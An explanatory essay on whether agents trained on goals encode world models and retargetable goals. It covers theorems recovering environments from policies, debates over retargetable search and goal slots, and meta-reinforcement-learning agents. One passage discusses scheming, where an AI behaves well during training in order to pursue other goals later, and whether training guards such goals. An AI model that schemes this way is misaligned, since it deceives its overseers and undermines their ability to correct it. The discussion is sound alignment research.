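The instruction makes the robot more likely to go left, but not quite enough to overcome its habit. Guidance strengthens the instruction's effect enough that the robot goes left. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, SIMA did noticeably worse in three research environments without guidance, though still much better than the version trained without language.

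Guidance can only amplify an effect that already exists. If the robot has learned to ignore its instructions, the difference between the two scores is zero, and no value of λ will help. Fixing this requires training the robot with several instructions for the same scene and rewarding it only when it follows the right one.

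## A theorem: agents that reach many goals encode their environment

Tests on game-playing agents and robots show whether an agent can follow a new goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at a wide range of goals. It proves that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the environment's transition function, to within a known error.

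The paper compares the theorem with two familiar problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem covers the remaining case, finding the world model from the policy and the goals.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay the same over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the true state, and its policy is deterministic.

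A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, on the next step, or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a set of alternative sequences of which the agent needs to complete only one. The *depth* of a sequence is the number of simple goals in it, so "Eventually reach cell 1, and then eventually reach cell 5" has depth 2. The depth of a goal with several alternative sequences is that of the longest one.

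The agent's capability is described by two numbers, a maximum goal depth n and a *failure rate* δ. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy for a goal succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in state s leads to state s′, and P̂ the estimate from the agent's choices. Then

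|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0 and 0.10 if δ = 0.5. Halving the error requires goals about four times as deep. If P is 0 or 1, the error is zero, so the ordinary corridor, where moves never misfire, can be recovered exactly. Rare events are harder to estimate because the error bound can exceed the probability. For P = 0.01, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.014, so the estimated probability might be zero.

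### Reading probabilities off choices

In the ordinary corridor, one question is enough to find out whether a step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4. The robot gets a choice of two goals:

- Move left first. Later, step right from cell 3 and end up somewhere other than cell 4.
- Move right first. Later, step right from cell 3 and end up in cell 4.

Only the second is possible, so any robot with δ below 1 will move right. The experimenter can tell which goal it has chosen from its first move alone.

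Suppose the floor is slippery and the step from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.7. The robot has to make ten attempts, returning to cell 3 each time. It can choose between two goals, which are to move left first and then succeed at most k times, or to move right first and then succeed more than k times. Since it can always get back to cell 3 eventually, its best chance at each goal depends only on k and the 0.7 success probability.

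| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

As k increases, an optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 7, the median number of successes. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7 for the probability of success. The robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow that range. Each attempt adds two to the depth and the first move adds one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts.

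A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose any option with at least half the best option's chance of success. It could therefore move left at k = 6, or still move right at k = 7, but it must choose correctly at k = 5 and k = 8. The switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

Repeating this for every transition recovers the whole transition function. The proof uses only these either-or goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal. The reasoning is similar to the argument for value equivalence, where enough different goals rule out every false model, but here the evidence comes from the policy alone.

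### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The method fails if the agent has to achieve every goal on its next step, because its first move is then the attempt itself and can't also signal a prediction about another action. To act optimally, the robot only needs to know which move gives it the best chance. It will move right whether right and left work with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.07 and 0.02.

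Richens and colleagues prove that even a complete record of such choices puts no limit on any single transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever those effects were, so the record is compatible with any value of that probability. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can therefore be optimal without its policy encoding the transition function.

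### Testing the method on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training.

They used simpler either-or goals, which a robot can meet with either a run of successes or a run of failures. For the slippery step, the probability of three successes in a row is 0.34, of one failure 0.3, and of four successes in a row 0.24. A robot that prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, must estimate the probability of success to be between 0.68 and 0.72.

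The table gives the average error in the recovered transition probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely at every depth tested, so δ was 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate for the better-trained agents, because these agents did well on average. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%.

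Beyond a depth of about 100, deeper goals hardly reduced the error, while more training reduced it a lot. Deeper goals only measure more precisely what an agent has already learned, so the remaining error probably comes from mistakes in the agents' own models. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers an agent's beliefs about the environment if the agent acts nearly optimally according to those beliefs.

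These agents were planners that used an explicit learned model to choose actions, although the recovery method had access only to the choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but not that an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) explains why average performance was enough. It proves that in a fully observed environment, a low average failure rate on the test goals implies a low average error in the recovered probabilities, even if the agent sometimes chooses at random. Individual probabilities could still be badly wrong.

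### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions while keeping a failure rate that holds for every goal. The first extension covers agents that choose at random. An agent that tosses a coin between two options always has at least half the best chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The new bound therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. It is also looser than the original. For P = 0.5 and a depth of 101, it is about 0.11 at δ = 0 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4.

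The second extension covers agents that can't see the true state. It applies even to a corridor robot whose sensor gives the same reading in every cell. The goals refer to the true cells and have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually make all the attempts it needs, and its chance of success will be as high as if it could see. It needs the transition probability only for its first move, when it chooses between the two goals.

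Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd, because the robot can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. The blind robot's readings are all the same, so it could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. The result might also fail if the robot is penalized for taking too long.

This also weakens the practical significance of the original theorem. If random wandering is optimal after the first move, the test goals require very little skill at navigation. Giving the agent one of these goals is close to asking it directly how likely something is. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that this class of goals "feels unnatural". An agent could be good at fetching objects or finding rooms and still do badly at choosing between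 "at most 31 successes" and "more than 31 successes".

The original proof uses goals that combine an enormous number of sequences, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with just two alternatives, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough. For a deterministic agent with δ below 0.5, the error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original bound.

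Nayebi concludes instead that when states are hidden, success need not reveal the transition function, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. The two results are compatible because Nayebi's goals concern what the agent will observe, not the true state. Success on these goals still requires memory. Suppose the robot passes a junction that looks the same on its way out and on its way back, but a left turn leads to a charger only on the way back. If the robot stores both situations the same way, it will predict wrongly in one of them.

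### Knowledge in patches

The sharpest published criticism is of the assumption that a single failure rate holds for all goals. By the original bound, even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals. But Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions from only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. The theorem still applies to such an agent at moderate depths, but we can't make the error as small as we like by using deeper goals.

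Lu and colleagues also show that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct an incorrect environment in which the same behaviour would count as good. An observer who assumes the agent is competent could then infer the wrong transitions from its behaviour.

Their alternative assesses one transition at a time. It asks either-or questions about that transition and accepts the agent's implied estimate only if the answers are consistent with the true probability. For accepted transitions, the error is at most

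(1/(1 − 2δ)) · [ 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ]

where n is now the number of attempts and δ must be below 0.5. In a maze with 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at accepted transitions, and the agent consistently took near-optimal routes to them. When they placed a pen and paper at rejected transitions, it often got stuck in loops.

The method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to accept a transition, so the low errors among accepted transitions are partly a result of selection. The method is useful for checking an agent in a known environment, but it can't reveal an unknown one. The maze agent was a planner with an explicit model, like those in the earlier experiment.

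Most agents probably learn only part of their environment. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that agents able to carry out intentions expressed in language must have partial world models, which cover only the states and actions relevant to those intentions. Nayebi states that no theorem of this kind can imply that an agent must learn distinctions its goals don't depend on, such as whether the corridor's lamp is on.

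### One model or many separate answers

The theorem assumes that the agent passes the swapping test, meaning that it still does well when someone changes its goal. It shows that the agent's policy, taken across all those goals, contains information about the environment. It doesn't show that the agent stores this information once, which the sharing test requires. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The conference proceedings list their paper as *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

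A collection of separate policies would satisfy the theorem too. Suppose a planning robot stores a probability of 0.7 for the slippery step and uses it to work out its first move for each k. A lookup robot stores only a list of first moves, one for each k. Both make the same first moves, so the method recovers the same probability from both. If someone polishes the floor and the probability falls to 0.4, the planning robot needs to change one number, while the lookup robot has to correct its entries for k = 4, 5 and 6.

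Errors could help distinguish a planner from a lookup robot. A planner with a wrong probability still gives answers that fit some probability, so they switch only once from right to left. A lookup robot might be wrong at k = 3 but correct at k = 2 and k = 4, which no single probability could explain. The basic recovery procedure would miss this because it stops at the first switch, but an experimenter could easily ask the remaining questions.

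Memory limits make a complete lookup table implausible for a large environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and 50 either-or goals for each probability would require 100,000 stored answers. A network with limited capacity would do better to store the probabilities and calculate the answers. This is a good reason to expect some sharing across goals, but the theorem doesn't assume limited capacity.

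Nayebi derives a property called informational modularity, which doesn't require an agent to have separate parts. If the test goals fall into groups, a successful agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter within each group, but it could store the distinctions for all the groups mixed together in a single code. The proof also treats memory as computed from the agent's history alone, with the goal entering afterwards. The split between memory and goal is therefore part of the mathematical description, and the proof doesn't show that agents work this way.

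Finally, the recovery method depends on changing the goal and watching how the choice changes. A fixed-reward agent has no goal input, so nobody can ask it these questions. Its policy still contains some information about the environment, and Harwood and colleagues calculate how much. Suppose an observer knows the reward, and at first considers every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. Learning the optimal deterministic policy then provides exactly

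|S| · log₂|A| bits

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. The policy identifies the best of |A| actions in each state, which is worth log₂|A| bits per state.

For five states and two actions, that comes to 5 bits. Specifying even one transition probability exactly can take infinitely many bits, so the policy leaves most of the environment undetermined. "Go right everywhere" shows that right is the better move in each cell, but not where a move left would lead. The network that produces the policy may contain more information than its actions reveal. Finding that information requires examining the network's internals, as researchers did when they searched for a transition model in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

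## Arguments over whether training on one goal produces a separate goal

A policy such as "go right everywhere" could come from a robot that has only learned to go right, or from one that stores a map of the corridor and its destination, 5, and works out its route every time. Neither robot received a goal as an input, but an engineer could change the second robot's stored destination from 5 to 1. AI safety researchers disagree about which kind of agent training tends to produce.

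### Retargetable search

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to give a trained AI a new goal. His post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for what we want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Set that process's input to the concept.

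Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and that training has given it a *retargetable search*, one that accepts different targets. The method would stop the AI from pursuing a different goal it had picked up in training, but someone would still have to choose a good target. If the AI has no retargetable search, Wentworth suggests, it might not be very dangerous.

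Many readers took "search" to mean generating whole plans and scoring each one. Wentworth's follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), gives a broader definition, in which a general-purpose search takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that does well on it. The definition doesn't specify how the search works internally, so such a search is hard to recognise in a network. *Searching for Search*, another post on the topic, concedes that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

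Wentworth expects such a search mainly because hard problems break up into smaller ones. A program planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento. These are route problems too, so the program can call itself with a new destination. It couldn't do this if Seattle were a fixed part of the search. So an agent rewarded only for reaching Seattle might still develop a search that accepts other cities. HIRO and Director have a built-in place for subgoals, but training would have to create one in this agent.

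The other reason is that training favours compact solutions. Suppose a network's weights hold N bits, and a policy works as long as k of them have particular values. The other bits can take any value, so the policy accounts for

2^(N − k) / 2^N = 2^(−k)

of all possible settings. A policy that needs 10 fewer bits is 1,024 times as common, which should make it easier for training to find. An agent that faces many problems can save bits by storing one search instead of a separate solution for each problem.

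That argument works only if the problems vary, as Wentworth says. In the five-cell corridor with one goal, "go right" takes up less space than a map and a search, so compactness favours the habit. If every episode had a new layout, the robot would have to work out a route instead of relying on a stored one. But new layouts change the route and the subgoals, not the final goal, so compactness could favour a general search whose final target is still fixed.

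Commenters on the follow-up disagreed about whether training favours compactness in this sense. Ivan Vendrov argued that it favours small weights rather than short descriptions. He added that if most of a model's parameters were free to vary, people should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they seemed to manage only a factor of about two before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq answered that a solution would be very common even if only half the directions were free, and that small weights and simple functions might go together. Vendrov also thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly. Even so, the post moved him substantially towards expecting search.

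### What a search's shortcuts depend on

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that search takes a lot of computation. A model that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to consider. Changing how the model scores plans wouldn't necessarily change which ones it considers.

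Wentworth replied that efficient search doesn't examine every possibility. A* search, a standard method for finding routes, always examines next the position with the lowest value of

f = moves made so far + estimated moves remaining

The estimate is a *heuristic*, a rule of thumb that guides the search. Shah thought good heuristics would be specific to the goal, so changing the goal would require changing the heuristic. But Wentworth pointed out that a search can generate heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. For example, if a maze's walls are ignored, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide a search through the real maze. This heuristic depends on the environment but works for any destination.

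He also gives the example of planning a trip to the shops. If someone's calendar is nearly full, it helps to find a free slot first, and the same is true for a meeting or a holiday. The constraint comes from the person's circumstances, so it affects many goals.

The disagreement matters because a heuristic for the wrong goal can be worse than no heuristic. Suppose a robot is in the middle of a large open grid, with an exit 20 squares to its right. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally. Someone then moves the exit to 20 squares to the robot's left. The table shows how many squares A* examines before it reaches the exit, if ties always go in its favour.

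| Estimate of moves remaining | Exit on the right | Exit on the left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 761 | 761 |
| Distance to the current exit | 20 | 20 |
| Distance to the original exit | 20 | 1,541 |

The last two searches are identical until the exit moves. The search with the outdated heuristic then takes twice as long as a search with no heuristic, because it explores the wrong side first. It still succeeds, but a robot with time to examine only 100 squares would fail. Retargeting that robot would require changing the heuristic too.

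Shah distinguished an AI that sets itself subgoals and passes them to a search routine from an AI that is, as a whole, a single search with one final goal. He saw no reason why training wouldn't fill the second with heuristics specific to its goal. Wentworth had roughly the first design in mind. He would change only the "outermost call", the one that searches for a plan for the whole task, and leave the AI free to choose its own subgoals.

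Shah then asked why training wouldn't already have fixed the outermost target in place, if doing so didn't harm the AI. Wentworth answered that the search still has to accept new subproblems. This explains why the inner calls need a changeable target, but not why the outermost call does. But if all the calls use the same routine, an engineer might be able to replace the outermost target even if the AI never changes it. Shah accepted that a trained program could have this structure, but still expected real systems to be tuned to their domains, with search playing a smaller part.

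### Stockfish and the price of specialisation

Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of making the chess engine Stockfish maximise its number of pawns instead of winning. Stockfish could still search through legal moves, but its rules for judging which moves are likely to win and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help. The commenter's version of the goal, maximising the highest number of pawns Stockfish ever has, is trivial because a player starts with eight pawns and can't gain any. Keeping as many as possible until move 40 would be a better test.

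Under the sharing test, the rules of chess carry over to the new goal, but most of what makes Stockfish strong does not. The commenter expects this specialised knowledge to multiply search speed rather than add to it, and compares random sorting with quicksort. Shuffling ten cards until they are in order takes 3,628,800 shuffles on average, while quicksort needs a few dozen comparisons.

According to one reply, most tasks do favour specialised systems, but those systems wouldn't be generally intelligent, and most of the extreme risk comes from systems that are. This may be right about which systems matter, but it concedes the point for a network trained on a single game. Another commenter argued that a general system would only have to pursue its new goal well enough, not as well as the old one. The first commenter answered that generality doesn't make all goals equally easy, since people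 can make large cubes of iron but are much better at seeking status. A retargeted AI might not be able to compete with AIs that kept their specialised goals.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) identifies parts of the chess network Leela that seem to work out the consequences of future moves. This weakens the claim that search takes too much computation for networks to learn, but it doesn't show that the look-ahead would serve any goal other than good chess.

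### Goal slots

The idea of a goal slot comes up in arguments about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes "some analyses" that treat an AI as having a goal slot and a separate "goal-achieving engine", so that changing what is in the slot would immediately and smoothly redirect the engine.

Carlsmith doesn't endorse this picture. In *Clean vs messy goal-directedness*, a section of the report, he calls it "a very open question" how far an AI's internal mechanisms will reflect the distinction between goal and engine. He calls an AI "clean" if its goal and engine can be neatly separated, and "messy" if they can't.

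The difference between clean and messy goal-directedness affects other arguments. In another section, *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, Carlsmith considers the idea that once the slot holds a goal that leads to the highest reward, further training will improve only the engine. He isn't sure this is right, and says it makes most sense if goal-directedness is fairly clean. In a messy AI, training that improved its skills might also change what it pursued.

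Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who write as AI Optimists, don't expect training to produce a goal slot separate from the engine that pursues the goal. They argue that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They quote Beren Millidge, whose *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the efficiency argument in more detail.

Millidge distinguishes between being able to build an AI with any goal and being able to switch its goal while it is running, and his argument concerns only switching. A planner with a replaceable reward function can switch goals easily, but planning at every step takes a lot of computation, so many agents learn a policy or value function tied to one reward instead. An agent trained only on reward, like MuZero, may also have a world model that omits whatever that reward doesn't depend on.

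A robot that collects coins in a building with 20 rooms would have to remember 20 yes-or-no facts, one for whether each room contains a coin. If it had to be ready to collect coins or any of nine other kinds of object, it would have to remember 200. If it were only ever rewarded for collecting coins, storing the other 180 facts would use memory without increasing its reward.

However, the robot could still have a replaceable target even if its memory is narrow. It might accept any room with a coin as its destination while knowing nothing about batteries. Millidge's argument is therefore more convincing against a slot that accepts every possible goal than against one limited to things the agent already keeps track of. He also describes a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, with humans and current AI systems both somewhere in the middle, so he doesn't claim that goals and knowledge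 always merge completely.

### Would goal slots arise for the same reason that networks generalise?

Wentworth replied to Belrose and Pope that training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts. Evolution selected whole organisms, and they ended up very modular.

His other reply uses one of Belrose and Pope's own examples against them. They reject the argument that AIs will probably scheme because more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. They point out that, by similar reasoning, networks would never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those 992 problems give wrong answers to the rest, yet such networks learn to answer new problems.

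One explanation is that a general rule for addition uses less of the network's capacity than memorised answers, leaving more weights free to vary. Wentworth argued that general-purpose search is also such a rule, so goal slots should appear for the same reason.

This argument requires search to be compact in the way that matters for neural networks. One of the essay's authors replied that nobody had defined search precisely enough to show this, and that networks might be biased against search. Wentworth agreed that he had no formal argument. He also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search saves space in the architectures of the time, and he expected most of the danger to come from different architectures. So they disagreed less about existing networks than it first appeared.

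Wentworth thought language models could search by imitating a person thinking aloud. Models that reason at length in text have since become much more common. But they usually get their tasks from a prompt, which is a goal input, so we can learn little from their success about agents trained on one fixed reward.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope also have a more basic objection to goal slots. They favour *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is a way of describing patterns in behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many heuristics that apply in different situations, and people may find it useful to summarise them as a goal. Belrose and Pope reject *goal realism*, their term for the view that goals are fundamental in explaining what an AI does.

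*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a similar division among researchers. Some attribute goals to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. Others look for distinct internal states that correspond to goals.

Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible situation. But this doesn't rule out an internal part that sets the goal. A thermostat's target temperature can't change without changing how the thermostat would behave, yet a single dial sets that target. Wentworth similarly replied that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to an internal mechanism as to behaviour.

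Belrose and Pope's example of a hospital planning system is harder to dismiss. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. The system has an explicit objective and a search, but its behaviour depends heavily on which plans the language model proposes. Belrose and Pope argue that if N were very large, the system would find plans that the classifier wrongly scores as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than become cunning at avoiding lawsuits.

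Suppose an engineer replaces the classifier with one that estimates cost. If N is small, the system will probably pick the cheapest of several ordinary operations. The system does well on the location test because its objective is in a known place and easy to replace. But it might do poorly on the swapping test because its proposals are still suited to the old task. This is close to Shah's objection about which plans a model considers.

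### What each side predicts

These arguments lead to different predictions about an agent trained on one reward. The table compares an agent that has developed a retargetable search with one that relies on heuristics for its original goal.

| Test | Retargetable search | Heuristics for one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Change the internal target | The agent takes a sensible route to the new target, even from unfamiliar places | The agent does much the same as before, or becomes incompetent |
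| Use a former subgoal as the final target | The agent reaches it and stays with it | The agent reaches it only where an old routine happens to lead there |
| Choose something irrelevant to the old reward | The agent succeeds if it represents that thing | The agent probably lacks the necessary knowledge |
| Allow little time per decision | Performance is somewhat worse than on the old goal | Performance is far worse than on the old goal |

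Both sides would expect more separation in an agent trained on many goals, so testing such an agent can't settle the dispute. A better test would keep the reward fixed and vary the layout, which creates new subproblems without changing the final goal. Wentworth's argument implies that the agent in this test would be somewhat retargetable, while the efficiency argument implies that the final goal would still shape its heuristics.

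Even a little variety in training can affect what an agent learns to pursue. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which the coin in a video game was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this.

Wentworth's argument depends more on the need for subgoals than his critics' arguments do. It applies best to tasks that require new combinations of steps, such as finding a different key for each door. But a long task may not require subgoals, because an ordinary agent without them could learn most of HIRO's behaviour from HIRO's experience. Using a stored routine for each familiar step might also take less computation than a search that accepts any step as its target.

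Limits on memory and computation could favour either side. When memory is scarce, one search procedure takes less space than thousands of stored solutions, but storing facts irrelevant to the reward also wastes space. When computation is scarce, stored solutions are better than search. A small network with plenty of time to compute is therefore a more promising place to look for retargetable search than a large one that has to act immediately.

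If researchers fail to retarget a small agent trained on one task, this will be only weak evidence against Wentworth, who expects retargetable search mainly in systems that face a wide variety of problems. Success would be more surprising on the efficiency argument, but it wouldn't necessarily show that the agent uses search. A robot with a simple habit of walking towards a green light would also change direction if someone edited its internal estimate of where the light was. The same could be true of a maze-solving network that researchers redirected by changing its activations. Researchers could test the robot by putting a wall between it and the false position of the light. If it had a retargetable search, it should find a way around the wall, but if it had only the habit, it would walk into it.

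## Agents that must infer the goal from reward

Some agents have a goal that changes from task to task and must work it out from the rewards they get. They fall between agents that receive their goal as an input and agents that only ever have one goal. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains agents on many related tasks so that they learn to master a new one quickly. An agent trained this way needs to keep track of the current goal, but it may have no component designed to store that goal.

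### A reward in one of four corners

Suppose a robot starts each episode in the centre of a square room, and the episode ends when it reaches a corner. One corner gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The rewarded corner stays the same for eight episodes, and then a new task begins with a corner picked at random. The table shows the probability that each corner holds the reward, given what the robot has found.

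| What the robot has found | North-east | South-east | South-west | North-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| North-east is empty | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| South-east is empty too | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| South-west is empty too | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the robot finds two corners empty, its memory has to represent both as ruled out and the other two as equally likely. It doesn't need to record which corner the robot tried first. If the third corner is also empty, the robot can infer that the reward is in the fourth without ever having received one there. Such a memory needs 15 states, one for each set of corners that could still hold the reward.

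Another robot could do equally well with four memory states. It tries the north-east corner first. If a corner gives a reward, the robot goes back to it, and otherwise it moves on to the next corner clockwise. It needs to remember only which corner to visit next, so it stores a plan instead of the first robot's belief about the reward.

An experimenter could tell the two robots apart by steering each one to the north-east corner and then the south-west corner, when both are empty. The first robot would then try the two remaining corners. The clockwise robot would try the north-west corner and, if that was empty, go back to the north-east one.

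### RL²: learning inside the network's memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current observation, its last action, the resulting reward, and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The memory persists across the episodes of a task and is reset before the next task. Training maximises the total reward over the task, so exploring early is worthwhile if it helps in later episodes.

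Training changes the network's weights slowly, over many tasks. Once the weights are fixed, the agent can still learn a new task quickly through changes in its memory. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single network does both kinds of learning. Unlike an ordinary policy, this network still needs rewards after training, because it uses them to infer the current goal.

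In one test, the agent looked for a target in random mazes, seeing only a first-person view. Each maze and its target stayed the same for two episodes. The agent's successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, though occasionally it seemed to forget where the target was and searched again. The maze was also new to the agent in the first episode, so the improvement can't be attributed to remembering the target alone. An agent that remembered only the dead ends would also have been faster the second time.

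Bandit problems remove this complication. The agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or *arms*, without knowing how likely each is to pay out. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the training rather than a lack of memory.

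### PEARL and VariBAD: a variable for the inferred task

Other designers give the inferred task its own variable. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), an agent called PEARL works like this:

1. An inference network turns the agent's experience of the task so far into a probability distribution over a vector z.
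2. The agent draws one z at random from this distribution.
3. The policy π(a | s, z) acts on that z for a whole episode, as if the guess were correct.
4. The agent adds the new experience to the old and draws again.

After two empty corners, an ideal PEARL robot would guess south-west or north-west, each half the time, and go there. The policy has the same form as a goal-conditioned policy, with z in place of g. Each recorded step contributes one factor to the distribution:

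q(z | c₁, …, c_N) ∝ Ψ(z | c₁) × … × Ψ(z | c_N)

where c₁ to c_N are the recorded steps. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, neither does the order in which the robot visited the corners.

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a simulated point that had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only near it. After about five attempts, PEARL began to adapt to goals it had not trained on. A version that always used a single best guess for z failed because it could not try different possibilities. During training, however, the agent received a more informative reward that guided it even when it was far from the goal.

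*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole distribution over a task variable m instead of one guess. A recurrent encoder produces the mean and spread of m and updates them at every step. During training, a decoder uses m to predict the states and rewards of the whole task, including future ones. The policy can then take uncertainty about the task into account and search efficiently, while PEARL may search the same places repeatedly as it tests one guess after another.

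Their grid experiment closely resembles the four corners. The agent had to find a hidden goal in a grid of 25 cells, and it returned to its starting point after each episode of 15 steps. Once the agent had visited a cell, the decoder predicted almost no chance of reward there. When the agent found the goal, the spread of m dropped almost to zero. From the third episode, the agent did as well as one that knew the goal from the start. The best possible learner would reach that level in the second episode, and a learner that tests one guess at a time would take six episodes.

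| | RL² | PEARL | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy uses to identify the task | The network's general memory | One guess, z | The mean and spread of m |
| What trains this information | Reward | Errors in estimated value | Errors in predicted states and rewards |
| When it changes | Every step | Between episodes | Every step |

VariBAD without its decoder and the decoder's training objective is essentially RL². *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a separate inference module usually needs such an objective because it gets no training signal from the policy. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they could usually train VariBAD's encoder without the policy's training signal. The encoder then learns only to predict, and the policy learns to act on the predictions.

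PEARL and VariBAD cleanly separate what changes between tasks from what stays the same. This is not quite a separation between goals and knowledge, because either part can include facts about the environment. In one of PEARL's tests, for example, the goal was always to walk forward but the robot's body varied, so the variable z described the body.

### AdA: a known goal and unknown rules

AdA, a DeepMind agent described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), uses the same kind of learning mainly to gain knowledge about its environment. As in the earlier XLand work, the agent receives its goal as an input, but it often has to discover how objects interact. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear.

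AdA gets several attempts at each task, and its memory carries over between them. With more attempts, it improved on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as people did. In one of these, it tried different pairs of objects until it found the right one, then repeated the solution more efficiently. AdA needed a memory that could look back at particular past moments. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt.

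The earlier XLand agent kept its goal out of its memory network. AdA combines the goal, the image, the last reward and other inputs into one vector before passing them to its memory network. AdA can still use the same memory to learn new rules for many goals, but its design doesn't keep the rules and the goal separate.

### What the memory contains when nobody designs it

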